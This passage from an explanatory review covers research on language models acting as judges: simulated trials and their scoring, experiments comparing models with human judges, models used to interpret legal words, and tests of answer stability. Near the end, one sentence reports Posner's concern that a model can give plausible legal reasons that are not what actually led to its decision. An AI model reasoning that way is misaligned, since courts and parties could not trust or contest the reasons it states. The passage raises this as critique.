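The last three rows are ablations, runs with one component removed to find out what it contributes. Without the hearing, the hit rate is still 0.870, so the hearing accounts for only two of the extra hits. It matters far more for probation, where it adds 45 correct answers, probably because the debate makes the agents discuss surrender, confession and similar grounds for leniency shortly before the judge agent decides. The agents have only the case file, so the hearing makes the model go over existing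 facts more thoroughly rather than producing new ones. A simple checklist of sentencing factors might achieve much of this with less computation, but Zhang and colleagues did not test one.

The two rival systems show that simulated debate can also make predictions of prison terms less accurate. AgentCourt simulates debates in which lawyer agents improve by arguing against each other, and AgentsCourt adds legal lookups to a simulated debate. Zhang and colleagues ran both on DeepSeek-V3 with the same search tools and number of debate rounds as SimCourt. Both had a higher relative error on prison terms than the plain model, and AgentsCourt's was much higher. Zhang and colleagues suggest that too little interaction and unprofessional agents can confuse the judge agent. They may be right, but AgentCourt was mainly meant to train lawyer agents, and the team behind a competing system chose the sentencing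 task on which it did poorly.

The case files are also tidier than those a court receives. DeepSeek-V3 extracted the indictment and the evidence from published case documents, and legal experts refined the result. The files may therefore already reflect what the court believed, as in the tests of judgment drafting.

### Twenty simulated trials beside the real ones

A formula can compare simulated sentences with real ones, but human readers have to judge how a hearing was conducted. Zhang and colleagues transcribed 20 trial videos from a public Chinese court website and had SimCourt run the same cases. The real hearings lasted 37 minutes on average. Three annotators who had passed China's legal qualification exam read each pair of transcripts in random order, without labels. On each of 30 points, such as neutrality, precise legal terms and the handling of objections, they chose the better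 transcript or declared a draw.

The annotators preferred the judge agent overall in 19 of the 20 cases, and the simulated prosecutor and attorney in all 20. These results probably overstate how well the agents conducted the trials.

Part of the problem is that Zhang and colleagues dropped the draws before taking the majority, so one vote for the simulation and two draws would apparently count as a win for the simulation. They report high agreement among the annotators, with a kappa of 0.833, where 1 is perfect, but they seem to have counted "draw" and "simulation better" as the same answer when calculating it. If so, the kappa measures agreement that the simulation was at least as good, which is a weaker finding than agreement that it was better.

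A larger problem is that readers may favor a transcript because it is fuller. In Case A, one of two cases the paper presents in detail, the defendant had taken an illegal firearm to the police and pleaded guilty. The real prosecutor cited one article of law, and the real attorney accepted the recommended ten months and asked for probation. In the simulated version, the prosecutor cited and explained several provisions, and the attorney argued for no more than six months. The simulation reads better, but the real attorney may have had good reasons for not attacking a recommendation the client could accept, and a judge who knows the law does not need it explained. Removing the labels probably did little to hide which transcripts were simulated, since transcribed speech is easy to tell apart from a model's prose.

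In Case B, the simulated trial read fluently but had procedural weaknesses. The defendant was accused of letting three people use drugs in a bedroom. The real judge had the bailiff show the defendant a signed statement so that the defendant could confirm the signature, and later ruled the evidence lawful, authentic and relevant. The judge agent only noted that both sides had given their views, then closed the stage. The simulated prosecutor put the accusation to the defendant in leading questions, while the real one asked whether the earlier statements were true.

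The scores are consistent with this. The simulated prosecutor won on lawful questioning in only 40% of cases, and the judge agent won on controlling the legality of cross-examination in 55%, the two lowest results among the 30 points. Both concern rules that protect the defendant. A court would care more about these rules than about clear structure or terminology, but an overall preference lets good style make up for poor performance on them. A better test would plant procedural faults in some of the transcripts and measure how often the annotators notice them.

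### A civil trial and thirteen changes to it

*Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, June 2026) presents a system that simulates Chinese civil trials, with agents as judge, plaintiff and defendant. The hearing again has five stages: opening formalities, investigation, debate, final statements and judgment. After the main stages, a separate model summarizes the disputed issues, the evidence and the key figures for the agents to use later. The agents can also search more than 17,000 legal provisions.

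The 100 test cases come from CaseGen, the collection of cases described earlier. A model grader, Kimi-K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, compared each generated judgment with the reference judgment and gave five marks out of 10. The total is a weighted average:

score = 0.35 × conclusion + 0.20 × liability + 0.25 × sums + 0.10 × legal basis + 0.10 × multiple parties or claims

In the invoice claim, the conclusion would be that the printer wins in part, the liability finding would be that the restaurant owes the money, and the sum would be €3,000.

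With Kimi-K2.5 as the judge agent, the simulated trial scored 5.19, compared with 5.11 when the same model wrote the judgment directly from the facts. Almost all of this small gain came from liability, which rose from 5.44 to 5.86, while the score for the conclusion fell slightly. The gain was larger with DeepSeek (from 4.68 to 5.03) and GLM (from 4.98 to 5.31).

The simulated hearing may not account for all of the improvement. The plain models worked from the facts alone, while the simulated trials also had the pleadings, the evidence and the statute search. In a later test on 30 of the cases, removing the search lowered the simulated trial's score by 0.38, which is more than the simulated trial had gained over the plain version of any model. A fairer comparison would give the plain models the same material and search tool.

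Using these 30 cases, Chen and colleagues changed one condition of the simulation at a time and kept the rest the same.

| Change | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | – |
| No statute search | 5.09 | −0.38 |
| No facts established by the real court | 4.95 | −0.52 |
| More emphasis on local regulations | 5.44 | −0.03 |
| Search limited to the Civil Code | 5.31 | −0.16 |
| Stronger plaintiff | 5.82 | +0.35 |
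| Stronger defendant | 4.91 | −0.56 |
| Different order of evidence | 5.09 | −0.38 |
| Formalist judge | 4.84 | −0.63 |
| Judge who puts substance over form | 4.57 | −0.90 |
| Highly empathetic judge | 4.91 | −0.56 |
| Impatient judge | 4.66 | −0.81 |
| Pressure to close cases | 4.89 | −0.58 |
| Pressure from public opinion | 5.14 | −0.33 |

In the standard set-up, the judge agent receives the facts that the real court established, so it doesn't have to determine them from the simulated hearing. The second change withholds these facts, which puts the agent in the position of a trial judge, and the score drops to 4.95.

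The order of the evidence should not affect a judgment. In the invoice claim, the restaurant should owe the same amount whether the judge sees the approved proofs or the misprinted menus first. Pressure to close cases and impatience are also familiar risks in a busy court. Both mainly affected the sums, for which the mark fell from 4.73 to 4.07 under pressure to close cases and to 3.77 with the impatient judge.

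Chen and colleagues consider most of the changes systematic and interpretable, and treat this as evidence that the simulation is reliable. These qualities may make the system useful for studying courts. But for a party to a case, a judgment that changes with the order of the evidence is less reliable, even if the change is easy to explain.

The size of each change's effect is also unclear. Twelve of the 13 changes lowered the score, including opposing judge profiles such as formalism and substance over form. Perhaps any extra instruction distracts the judge agent, but Chen and colleagues did not test a neutral one for comparison. All 13 results also share a single baseline, and the paper reports only averages. If the unchanged version happened to do unusually well on these 30 cases, nearly every change would look harmful.

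The score also measures only how far a decision is from the real judgment, not which party the difference favors, so an impatient judge agent could have awarded too much or too little. The results for the stronger parties are ambiguous for the same reason. Chen and colleagues suggest that a better plaintiff makes the claims and remedies clearer. But if plaintiffs won most of the real cases, a judge agent that gave in to the better-argued side would also score higher with a strong plaintiff and lower with a strong defendant. Separating these explanations would require a direct test of persuadability, meaning how much a decision depends on the quality of the argument when the facts and the law stay the same.

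The summaries between stages mattered as much as many of these changes. When Chen and colleagues kept the same judge agent and replaced only the model that writes the summaries, the score fell from 5.47 to 5.07 with a mid-sized Qwen model and to 5.00 with a small one. In a further test, the mid-sized Qwen model played both parties and wrote the summaries. Kimi-K2.5 scored 4.88 as judge, while GLM-5 and a large Qwen model each scored 5.39. Since Kimi-K2.5 was also the grader, this is some evidence that it did not strongly favour its own judgments.

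The judge agent can search for statutes after the final statements, while it writes the judgment, which would cause trouble in a European court. If it relied on a provision that nobody had raised, the parties would have had no chance to comment on it. The proceedings in the Italian traffic accident case were unfair for the same reason. A real system would need to reopen the hearing, or search before the debate.

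### How often agents miss a step

*Ready Jurist One* (Jia, Yue and colleagues, 2025) presents J1-Envs, a test environment that, unlike the scores described so far, directly measures whether a hearing followed the rules. J1-Envs includes 93 civil and 69 criminal hearings in which the tested model plays the judge and another model, usually GPT-4o, plays everyone else.

The judge agent receives a written list of stages and the actions required in each. In the opening stage of a civil hearing, it must confirm who the parties are, announce the composition of the court, explain the parties' rights and ask each side whether it wants another judge. Afterwards, a model grader divides the transcript into stages and answers yes-or-no questions about each action. A stage counts as complete only if the judge agent carried out every required action in it. An action performed in the wrong stage counts as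 missing, so the results do not distinguish skipped actions from misordered ones.

GPT-4o completed 86% of the stages in civil hearings but only 46% in criminal ones. Claude 3.7 completed 65% in civil hearings and 48% in criminal ones. Gemma 3, a mid-sized open model, had the best result in criminal hearings, at 53%. Jia and colleagues attribute the lower criminal scores to the larger number of participants. The opening formalities caused particular difficulty, even though the judge agent's instructions listed them.

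The criminal hearings were also unusually easy in one respect, because the defendant is instructed to sound remorseful and to reply that they have no objection whenever the judge asks about the evidence. The test includes no defendant who disputes a confession, which would make the procedure harder.

Some failures had more to do with the software than with the law. The judge agent must begin each turn with a phrase that names the person it is addressing, and when GPT-4o omitted this phrase, the conversation could loop. If a judge agent performs several required actions in one turn, the grader may recognize only the first, although a human judge might well read out all the rights together. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained for long reasoning, tended to end the civil hearing after about one turn and scored close to zero. The most common failure, however, was that the hearing ended without a judgment.

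A model's score can also depend on the other participants. GPT-4o's procedural score in criminal hearings fell from 49.3 out of 100 to 21.1 when a Qwen model played the other roles, while DeepSeek-V3's rose slightly, from 42.4 to 45.4. Jia and colleagues regard such differences as expected and acceptable, but a court has reason to worry about them because real litigants vary much more than two language models do.

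Following the procedure did not guarantee a good judgment. GPT-4o scored highest on procedure in civil hearings but only 28.5 out of 100 on the judgment. In a case about a tyre that burst in a pothole, it completed most of the steps over 32 turns and then held the road company fully liable. The real court had reduced the damages because the driver had not been careful enough.

These models are from 2025 or earlier. Current models handle long tasks much better, so completion rates are probably higher now, but measuring any increase would require repeating the test.

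*LawThinker* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) adds checks to try to reduce missed steps. Whenever the agent looks something up, the program runs a verifier before the agent can continue. The verifier can compare a cited article with its official text, and check whether the article fits the facts and whether the agent is following the required sequence. It uses the same language model as the agent but with separate instructions, so that it is less likely to accept the agent's earlier reasoning without checking it. A memory stores legal material that has passed these checks.

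On the J1-Envs hearings, with a Qwen model as the judge, LawThinker raised the procedural score from 42.5 to 50.3 in civil cases and from 33.7 to 41.5 in criminal ones. Each gain closes only about an eighth of the gap to a perfect score. The four other methods that could search for legal material, all without a verifier, scored between 23.8 and 28.9 on criminal procedure, lower than the same model without any tools. A plausible explanation is that the search results distract the model from the sequence of the hearing.

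The gaps were concentrated in the early stages. Yang and colleagues found that most of the methods they compared with LawThinker completed less than 25% of the preparation and investigation stages, while every method completed more than half of the debate stages. Models are good at producing arguments but worse at asking the routine questions that establish who is present, what each side disputes and whether anyone objects to the judge.

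*LEGALWORLD* (Zuo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict these results. It simulates a Chinese civil dispute from the first meeting with a lawyer to the judgment on appeal. Its evaluation collected 18,992 ratings of the simulated proceedings from 217 people with legal training, recruited through Chinese universities. The average rating for procedural compliance in the first trial was 8.94 out of 10. For the realism of all stages together, including how smoothly they flow, the raters gave 8.96 and a model grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave 8.00.

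Two differences explain much of the contrast. In LegalWorld, ordinary software runs the phases of the trial in a fixed order and prompts each agent when it is due to speak. A judge agent can still leave out a question within a phase, but it cannot skip or move the phase. In J1-Envs, the judge agent has to manage the sequence itself. The measures also differ. An overall rating from 0 to 10 does not require the rater to check each action, so a missing question is easy to overlook in a long and otherwise fluent transcript.

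Letting ordinary software control the sequence is probably the better design for a court, at least for routine hearings, but it works less well when something unexpected happens. LegalWorld leaves out objections to the court's jurisdiction, counterclaims, expert opinions and failed settlements. An objection to jurisdiction can determine whether the judgment will be valid, and a fixed sequence needs a branch for it.

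### How errors add up over a trial

A system can be accurate at every stage and still get many trials wrong. Suppose an agent handles each of five stages correctly 98% of the time, and an error at one stage does not affect the chance of an error at another. The probability that the whole trial is free of errors is

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904

Roughly one trial in ten contains at least one faulty stage. Each stage consists of several actions, and the civil script in J1-Envs lists about 20 in total. If the agent performed each action correctly 98% of the time, about 67% of trials (0.98²⁰) would be free of errors. To get 98% of trials right, it would need to perform each action correctly about 99.9% of the time.

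In practice, errors at different stages are unlikely to be independent. If they tend to occur in the same trials, perhaps because some cases are confusing throughout, more trials will have no errors at all. If each of five stages is correct in 98% of trials and the errors always coincide, 98% of trials will be faultless and the other 2% will have an error at every stage.

Zuo and colleagues tested how an early fault spreads by altering the written pleadings and rerunning a simulated trial. Deleting or reversing important parts, such as the claims or the list of evidence, reduced the lawyer agent's score in the first trial from 55 to 28 out of 100. The same kind of change before the appeal reduced its score there from 58 to 30. Better pleadings raised the two scores by 8 and 10 points. The scores measure the lawyer agent's performance, not the judgment. A typical drafting mistake would probably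 do less harm than these drastic changes, but the agents did not recover from the bad start.

Some errors are hard to detect because they spread without affecting the outcome, so a check of the result alone misses them. Yang and colleagues give the example of a man who wants child support back after learning that he is not the father. A model correctly answered that he could reclaim it, but relied on Article 985 of the Chinese Civil Code instead of Article 122 and then built a coherent explanation on the wrong provision.

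Checks between stages improve the accuracy of the whole trial more than that of any single stage. If a check corrected half of the errors at each stage, accuracy per stage would rise from 98% to 99%, and the share of faultless trials would rise from about 90% to 95%. A judge who reviews only the final judgment has more difficulty finding errors, because the text may not show that an agent failed to ask a question.

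The calculation also gives every fault the same weight, although forgetting to announce the composition of the court is far less serious than never letting the restaurant respond to the printer's evidence about the proofs.

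## Experiments that set models against human judges

A reference judgment shows how one court decided a case, but not whether other judges would have agreed. Some researchers have therefore given the same case to a language model and to dozens of human judges. These experiments show how much the judges differ from one another. Because the researchers write the case file, they can also change one detail and see whether it affects the judges' decisions, the model's, or both.

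The models in these experiments only choose an outcome, such as how long a prison term should be or which law applies. In the best-known studies, they followed the law more strictly than the judges did. Legal scholars disagree about whether this strictness would make them better judges.

### A war crimes appeal

The first study reused an experiment on human judges from Spamann and Klöhn's *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016). In that experiment, US federal judges had 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real case from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, a United Nations war crimes court. The briefs focused on one easily understood legal issue.

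The experiment had a 2 × 2 design, which varied two details to make four versions of the file. The defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision was either consistent with precedent or not. Each judge saw only one version. A researcher could do the same with the invoice claim by separately varying whether an earlier case favours the restaurant and whether its owner is likeable.

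The precedent had no detectable effect on whether judges upheld the lower court's decision, but they upheld it 45 percentage points more often for one defendant than for the other. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and other legal and policy considerations but did not mention the defendant's characteristics.

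A later study, *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024), compared 31 of these judges' decisions with those of 91 students from elite American law schools. The students reacted to the precedent but not to the defendant. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and its decisions followed the same pattern as the students'.

| Who decided | Effect of precedent | Effect of sympathy |
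|---|---|---|
| 31 federal judges | None detected | Strong |
| 91 law students | Strong | None detected |
| GPT-4o | Strong | None detected |

Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and, in other prompts, telling it to take sympathy into account. Its responses mentioned the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

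The 31 judges were split among four versions, so each version had only about eight. But the lack of an effect from precedent was probably not due to chance. In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann and colleagues (2021) gave a similar appeal to 299 judges from seven countries and also found no effect of precedent.

The judges may not have been ignoring the law. Spamann and Klöhn describe their precedent as weak, so a judge could legitimately have given it little weight. GPT-4o may have given it too much. The sympathy effect is harder to defend, because the researchers chose characteristics that should not have affected the legal question.

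Posner and Saran argue that because GPT-4o resembles students, it must be a worse judge than professionals unless students are better judges than professionals. This assumes that judges learn to depart from precedent because experience improves their judgment. They might also do so because they pick up bad habits or grow confident that nobody will overturn them. The resemblance does show that GPT-4o would be a poor substitute for judges in research on how judges behave. Holste and Spamann (2023), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, reach a similar conclusion about lay people, who mostly behave very differently from judges in specifically legal tasks.

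### A car accident and the law of two states

*Silicon Formalism*, the second study by the same two researchers, tested GPT-5 on a choice-of-law problem. When a dispute has links to several states, the court must first decide which state's law applies.

The case came from an experiment in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, in which Klerman and Spamann (2024) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a fictitious car accident claim. Each judge was asked to imagine sitting in Wyoming or South Dakota and had to choose between Kansas and Nebraska law. The versions of the case differed in where the accident happened and where both parties lived, and in which party was more sympathetic.

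The two courts allowed a comparison of a rule with a standard. A rule attaches a result to a fixed condition, while a standard leaves the judge to assess the circumstances. In the printer's contract, giving the restaurant seven days to report misprints would be a rule, and giving it "a reasonable time" would be a standard. Wyoming traditionally follows a rule, applying the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota uses a standard, applying the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. In their summary of the experiment, Spamann and Klerman explain that critics expect such open-ended tests to let judges decide in biased ways.

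The experiment gave little support to either side of that debate. Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges or that the rule constrained them more than the standard. Unlike in the war crimes appeal, they found no effect of sympathy. Sympathy therefore does not consistently sway human judges, and the first experiment alone is a poor guide to how they decide.

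GPT-5 followed the law in every version, whichever court it was supposed to be. So did Google's Gemini 3 Pro, though some other models made errors. The reported compliance rates are 100% for GPT-5 and 52% for the judges. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, likewise reports that the human judges were inconsistent and made some errors, while the models applied the rules without a mistake.

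The judges' 52% compliance rate may reflect a shared view of what the injured person deserved rather than confusion about the law. In the 2021 version of their paper, Klerman and Spamann noted that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap on damages. If the cap applied in half of the versions of the case, a judge who always awarded full compensation would comply 50% of the time, the same rate expected from guessing between the two laws.

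Posner and Saran count any departure from their reading of the law as an "error". They accept that a judge who applies a standard may be using the discretion it allows. That defence is weaker under a rule, but the judges also made errors when applying rules, and their compliance rate was not significantly higher than under standards.

The judges also worked under harder conditions than usual. Federal judges normally have law clerks to research a technical question and more than 50 minutes to answer it. GPT-5 may also have had an advantage, because the original experiment was public and could have been in its training data.

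Perfect results on one narrow question are also weak evidence of how well a model handles longer work. micro1's *LegalReasonBench* tests models on long, realistic legal matters. In its original evaluations, the two best models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1, both newer than GPT-5, scored 50.8% and 50.6%, and no model met every criterion on any matter. A court could reasonably use a current model to check a choice-of-law analysis, but should not assume that the rest of a draft is equally reliable.

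### Sentences close to the average

Sentencing gives judges more discretion than choice of law does, and no statute sets the exact sentence. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, Perry, Elyoseph and Solomon (2026) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. They prompted the models without examples, with a few examples, and with instructions to reason step by step.

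The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did, and every model was closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges themselves were. Perry and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the correct sentence, but treat the judges' average as a conservative benchmark. They argue that if a model does better than the judges even on this measure, it is closer to any plausible correct sentence. They conclude that properly prompted models can give more accurate sentences than human judges.

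A small example shows the problem with this inference. Suppose three judges impose 6, 12 and 18 months for the same offence. Their mean is 12, and their average distance from it is

(|6 − 12| + |12 − 12| + |18 − 12|) ÷ 3 = 4 months

A machine that always outputs "11 months", whatever the case file contains, is only 1 month from the judges' mean. That is closer than the judges typically are, and the same is true of any fixed answer between 8 and 16 months. This happens because individual judges' answers are spread around the mean, so an answer near the middle is closer to it than most of theirs.

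Nor is the machine closer than the average judge for every plausible correct sentence. Suppose the correct sentence is 18 months, because the victim's injuries were worse than two of the judges recognised. The judges are then wrong by 12, 6 and 0 months, an average of 6, while the machine is wrong by 7. In this example, the machine is closer than the average judge only if the correct sentence is below 16.5 months. That covers most of the range, so closeness to the judges' mean is some evidence of accuracy, but it fails in unusually serious cases, where a mistake may matter most. If the judges share a bias, their mean will reflect it too.

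The real models were presumably less crude than this machine. If the two offences warranted very different sentences, one fixed number could not have been close to the mean for both. But two cases are too few to show whether a model gives proper weight to an early guilty plea or a previous conviction. A better experiment would change such facts one at a time and check whether the model's sentence changed in the same direction as the judges' sentences and by a similar amount.

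The smaller variation also needs careful interpretation because the 123 judges are separate decision-makers, while repeated answers from Claude are more like one judge sentencing the same offender repeatedly. Different models can disagree sharply. In Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, researchers asked models whether someone should break a contract for a more profitable deal if the other party could be fully compensated. GPT-5 recommended it every time, Gemini Pro 71.3% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time, although all the models had correctly calculated when breaking the contract would be profitable.

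Those models gave advice rather than deciding a case, but the same could happen in sentencing. If courts bought different models, offenders might still receive different sentences for the same conduct. Using one model in all courts would reduce that disparity, but any mistake would recur in every similar case.

### Faithful to the law or lacking judgment

Scholars use "formalist" for a judge who applies legal rules strictly and "realist" for someone who thinks that fairness, sympathy and policy also shape decisions.

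The war crimes experiment is a good argument for formalism. The sympathetic and unsympathetic defendants had the same legal case but very different chances of winning. The judges' reasons did not reveal this, so a losing defendant would have had nothing specific to challenge on appeal. Similarly, the restaurant should not owe the printer more because the restaurant's owner is rude. A model that ignored how sympathetic the parties were would treat them more equally, although other irrelevant details, such as a party's ethnicity, might still affect its decisions.

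Posner and Saran see the human judges' apparent weakness as a strength. They argue that human judges can depart from a rule when following it would have bad moral, social or policy consequences, in a passage quoted in a column by Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, and a co-writer. Claude drafted a short summary of their paper, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, and suggested in it that AI could be valuable where strict application of rules is desirable and emotion might cloud judgment. Posner and Saran added in brackets that they doubted there were many such cases.

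The experiments do not show that the judges departed from the law for good reasons. In the war crimes appeal, the judges reacted to how likeable the defendant was, which is different from recognising that a precedent would lead to injustice. To test for wisdom, researchers would need cases in which following a rule produces a clearly unfair result.

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) reports six experiments using short case descriptions in which a legal rule conflicted with fairness in the particular case. The experiments collected about 50,000 decisions from lay people, legal professionals (including judges), and three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). People balanced the two considerations, while the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by justice.

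In the invoice claim, the restaurant might report the misprints one day after the seven-day deadline because the owner was in hospital. If Katz and Zamir are right, these models would either enforce the deadline or set it aside, depending on the instruction, while a human judge would be more likely to consider how important the deadline was and how good the excuse was. Telling the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would do, made them somewhat less rigid. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents had little effect, so requiring a model to give reasons may not make its decisions more careful.

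The strictness also varies with the model. *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs* (Roth, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a study in which Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim gave models moral dilemmas such as the trolley problem, where saving several people means sacrificing one. GPT-4 favoured saving the greater number, and an instruction to decide by moral duties instead barely changed its answers. OpenAI's o3-mini followed that instruction but did not balance duties against consequences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to the human participants. Claude's draft summary attributes formalism to model architecture, but models with broadly similar architectures behaved quite differently here, so training and instructions probably explain more of it.

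In 2026, Posner is sceptical about replacing judges with models. In the April lecture, Posner again compared the models with law students and asked whether anyone would want students as judges. One obstacle Posner sees is that a model can produce plausible legal arguments that are not what led to its decision. This is a serious concern for a court that has to give reasons, but it also applies to the judges in the war crimes experiment, whose reasons left out the factor that had influenced them most.

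Posner also points out that judges work within a hierarchy of courts and respond to political and social pressures, conditions that would be difficult to reproduce artificially. Models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, which justify decisions without showing how judges reached them. That would explain why GPT-4o resembled students, who learn from the same opinions, but it can't be the whole explanation, because large models also train on news and scholarship about how judges actually decide. Posner wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it" when a case is close.

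Some scholars doubt that better experiments could settle the dispute. Cox, who discussed the article *Hardwiring Hercules?* in a podcast (Frazier and Cox, 2026), argues that a right to a "better decision" from a person or a machine presupposes that we know what "better" means, and judges are often uncertain about what they ought to do. Posner and Saran themselves wrote that the answer may depend less on progress in AI than on questions about the nature of law that scholars have failed to resolve for centuries.

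This uncertainty is greatest where the law leaves room for choice, as it might when the misprints were reported late. But a model that applies a repealed statute or miscalculates interest is wrong under any theory of law.

In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) objects even to accurate predictions of how a good judge would decide, because they come from correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. Lowering the error rate therefore could not answer the objection. It matters most if the model decides alone, since a judge who only uses the prediction as a second opinion still has to weigh the case.

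### Asking a model what a word means

American judges have already begun to use models for a narrower question, the ordinary meaning of legal words. Many are textualists, who read a law as a reasonable person would have understood its words when legislators wrote it. They traditionally consult dictionaries, and some also search large collections of texts.

In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), a federal appeals court had to consider whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under an insurance policy. *Against AI Jurisprudence* (Pruss and Allen, 2025) describes how one of the judges, Kevin Newsom, asked ChatGPT about the word and argued in a separate opinion that judges should consider consulting models alongside other sources. The landscaping question ultimately did not determine the outcome.

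In *United States v. Deleon* (2024), a robber had pointed a gun at a cashier, and his sentence could be longer if he had "physically restrained" the victim. Judge Newsom asked three models several times what the phrase meant, and they consistently defined it as requiring tangible force, through bodily contact or some device. Their definitions agreed with the dictionaries and with Newsom's intuition that the longer sentence should not apply.

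Newsom argues that models learn from everyday language, take account of context and are easy for anyone to use. They may also be harder to manipulate than dictionaries if the judge documents the research. Newsom rejects taking a model's definition and mechanically applying it to the facts. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges?* reports on a panel whose speakers, including Newsom, agreed that a model should not be the final arbiter of a dispute.

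Two other supporters, Engel and McAdams, checked GPT against a survey in which 2,800 English speakers had said whether things such as buses, bicycles and ambulances were vehicles. They asked GPT to estimate, on a seven-point scale, how many participants would have called each one a vehicle. After trying several prompts, they found one that produced answers close enough to the survey results to make the method look promising.

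Pruss and Allen accept, for the sake of argument, that models could match public opinion very closely. They still oppose treating the output as evidence that settles what a law means, partly because the judge has to choose the context. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), textualist judges on the US Supreme Court disagreed about whether a 1964 ban on discrimination "because of" sex protected gay and transgender employees. The dispute was partly about whether attitudes in 1964 helped to explain the words, which no amount of data about language could settle. Requiring all judges to use the same prompt would make their answers more consistent, but the people who wrote the prompt and developed the model would then have chosen the context for them.

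Pruss and Allen also argue that ordinary meaning is not a pre-existing fact that can be measured. Textualists ask what a hypothetical reasonable reader would understand, and deciding what is reasonable involves a value judgment. On this view, Engel and McAdams adjusted their prompt until it reproduced a survey's results, rather than discovering a meaning that already existed.

Pruss and Allen's final argument is that even a perfect opinion poll could not replace a judge's decision, because a judge who followed it automatically would be no better than one who tossed a coin. The European Court of Human Rights relied on a similar principle when it criticised a French court for treating a minister's opinion as decisive. Pruss and Allen would allow a model no more authority than a dictionary. A judge could ask it what "vehicle" usually means, but not whether a parent with a pushchair broke a rule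 against vehicles in the park. They also expect judges to try different models or prompts until they get the answer they want.

Defining a word and deciding a case are sometimes hard to separate, which weakens Newsom's possible reply that this last argument attacks a practice he has already rejected. In the robbery case, the robber had only pointed the gun, so once "physically restrained" was defined to require tangible force, there was almost nothing left to decide.

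Another argument for using models is that the alternatives have similar faults, since judges can pick the dictionary that suits them and nobody can inspect their intuition. *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) proposes using models to check judges' intuitions about what ordinary people consider reasonable. This would be useful only if the models' answers were stable and close to what people think, and the evidence is mixed. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) reports that chatbots did well in some areas but showed worrying trends. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) found that models changed their interpretation with the format of the question and matched human judgments poorly. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) concludes that models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

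Contracts offer a better test because the parties' actual words can provide a right answer. Hoffman's *Contract MadLibs* describes an experiment in which readers saw several real contracts, each missing one negotiated term, and tried to identify that term from four options. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. About 465 lay people were right roughly half the time, and law students and lawyers did only slightly better. Language models were right almost 90% of the time.

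This is good evidence that models can recover information about an agreement that most readers miss, unless the models had already seen the contracts in training. It does not answer Pruss and Allen on statutes, which have no hidden sentence to recover, and it does not fully solve the problem for contracts. If the printer and the restaurant never discussed who pays for misprints in approved proofs, a model can predict what similar businesses usually agree, but these two may have wanted something else. The researchers suggest that courts treat such predictions as ordinary evidence, which would at least give the restaurant a chance to contest them.

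## Tests that change what should not matter

In the counterfactual method, a researcher changes one legally irrelevant detail of a case and compares the decisions, as in the war crimes appeal. This is much cheaper with language models than with judges. One version of the invoice claim might describe the restaurant's owner as wealthy and the other as poor. If the sum changes, something other than the law has affected it.

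The method does not need a correct answer, which is its main advantage over comparison with a reference judgment. But the changed detail must be irrelevant, which is harder to ensure than it sounds. The researcher also needs to know how much the model's decisions vary when nothing in the file changes.

### The same question twenty times

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) measured this variation on hard cases, using 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented. The researchers used OpenAI's o1 to condense each decision into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed. They then asked three other models which party should win, repeating each question 20 times. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices, to zero.

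A model counted as unstable on a question if even one of its 20 answers named a different party from the rest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. The cause may be hardware, since different servers can round numbers slightly differently. o1 was unstable on 14 of the 50 questions it was tested on, but OpenAI fixes its temperature at 1, so some variation was to be expected.

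A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in how much weight they gave each interest. This is reassuring about the reasoning, but a judge who reads only one answer cannot tell that the next might reach the opposite conclusion. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare this with a Virginia judge who tossed a coin to settle a custody dispute and was permanently removed from office by the state's Supreme Court.

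It is unclear whether newer models are more consistent. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had models decide 15 split appeals from the facts and the legal question alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer in 95% to 97% of runs, depending on how much reasoning they allowed it. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 89% to 93%. These results can't be compared directly with the earlier percentages, which look worse but count questions rather than runs. If a model had a 3% chance of departing from its usual answer on each run of every question, about 46% of questions would produce at least one departure in 20 runs (1 − 0.97²⁰).

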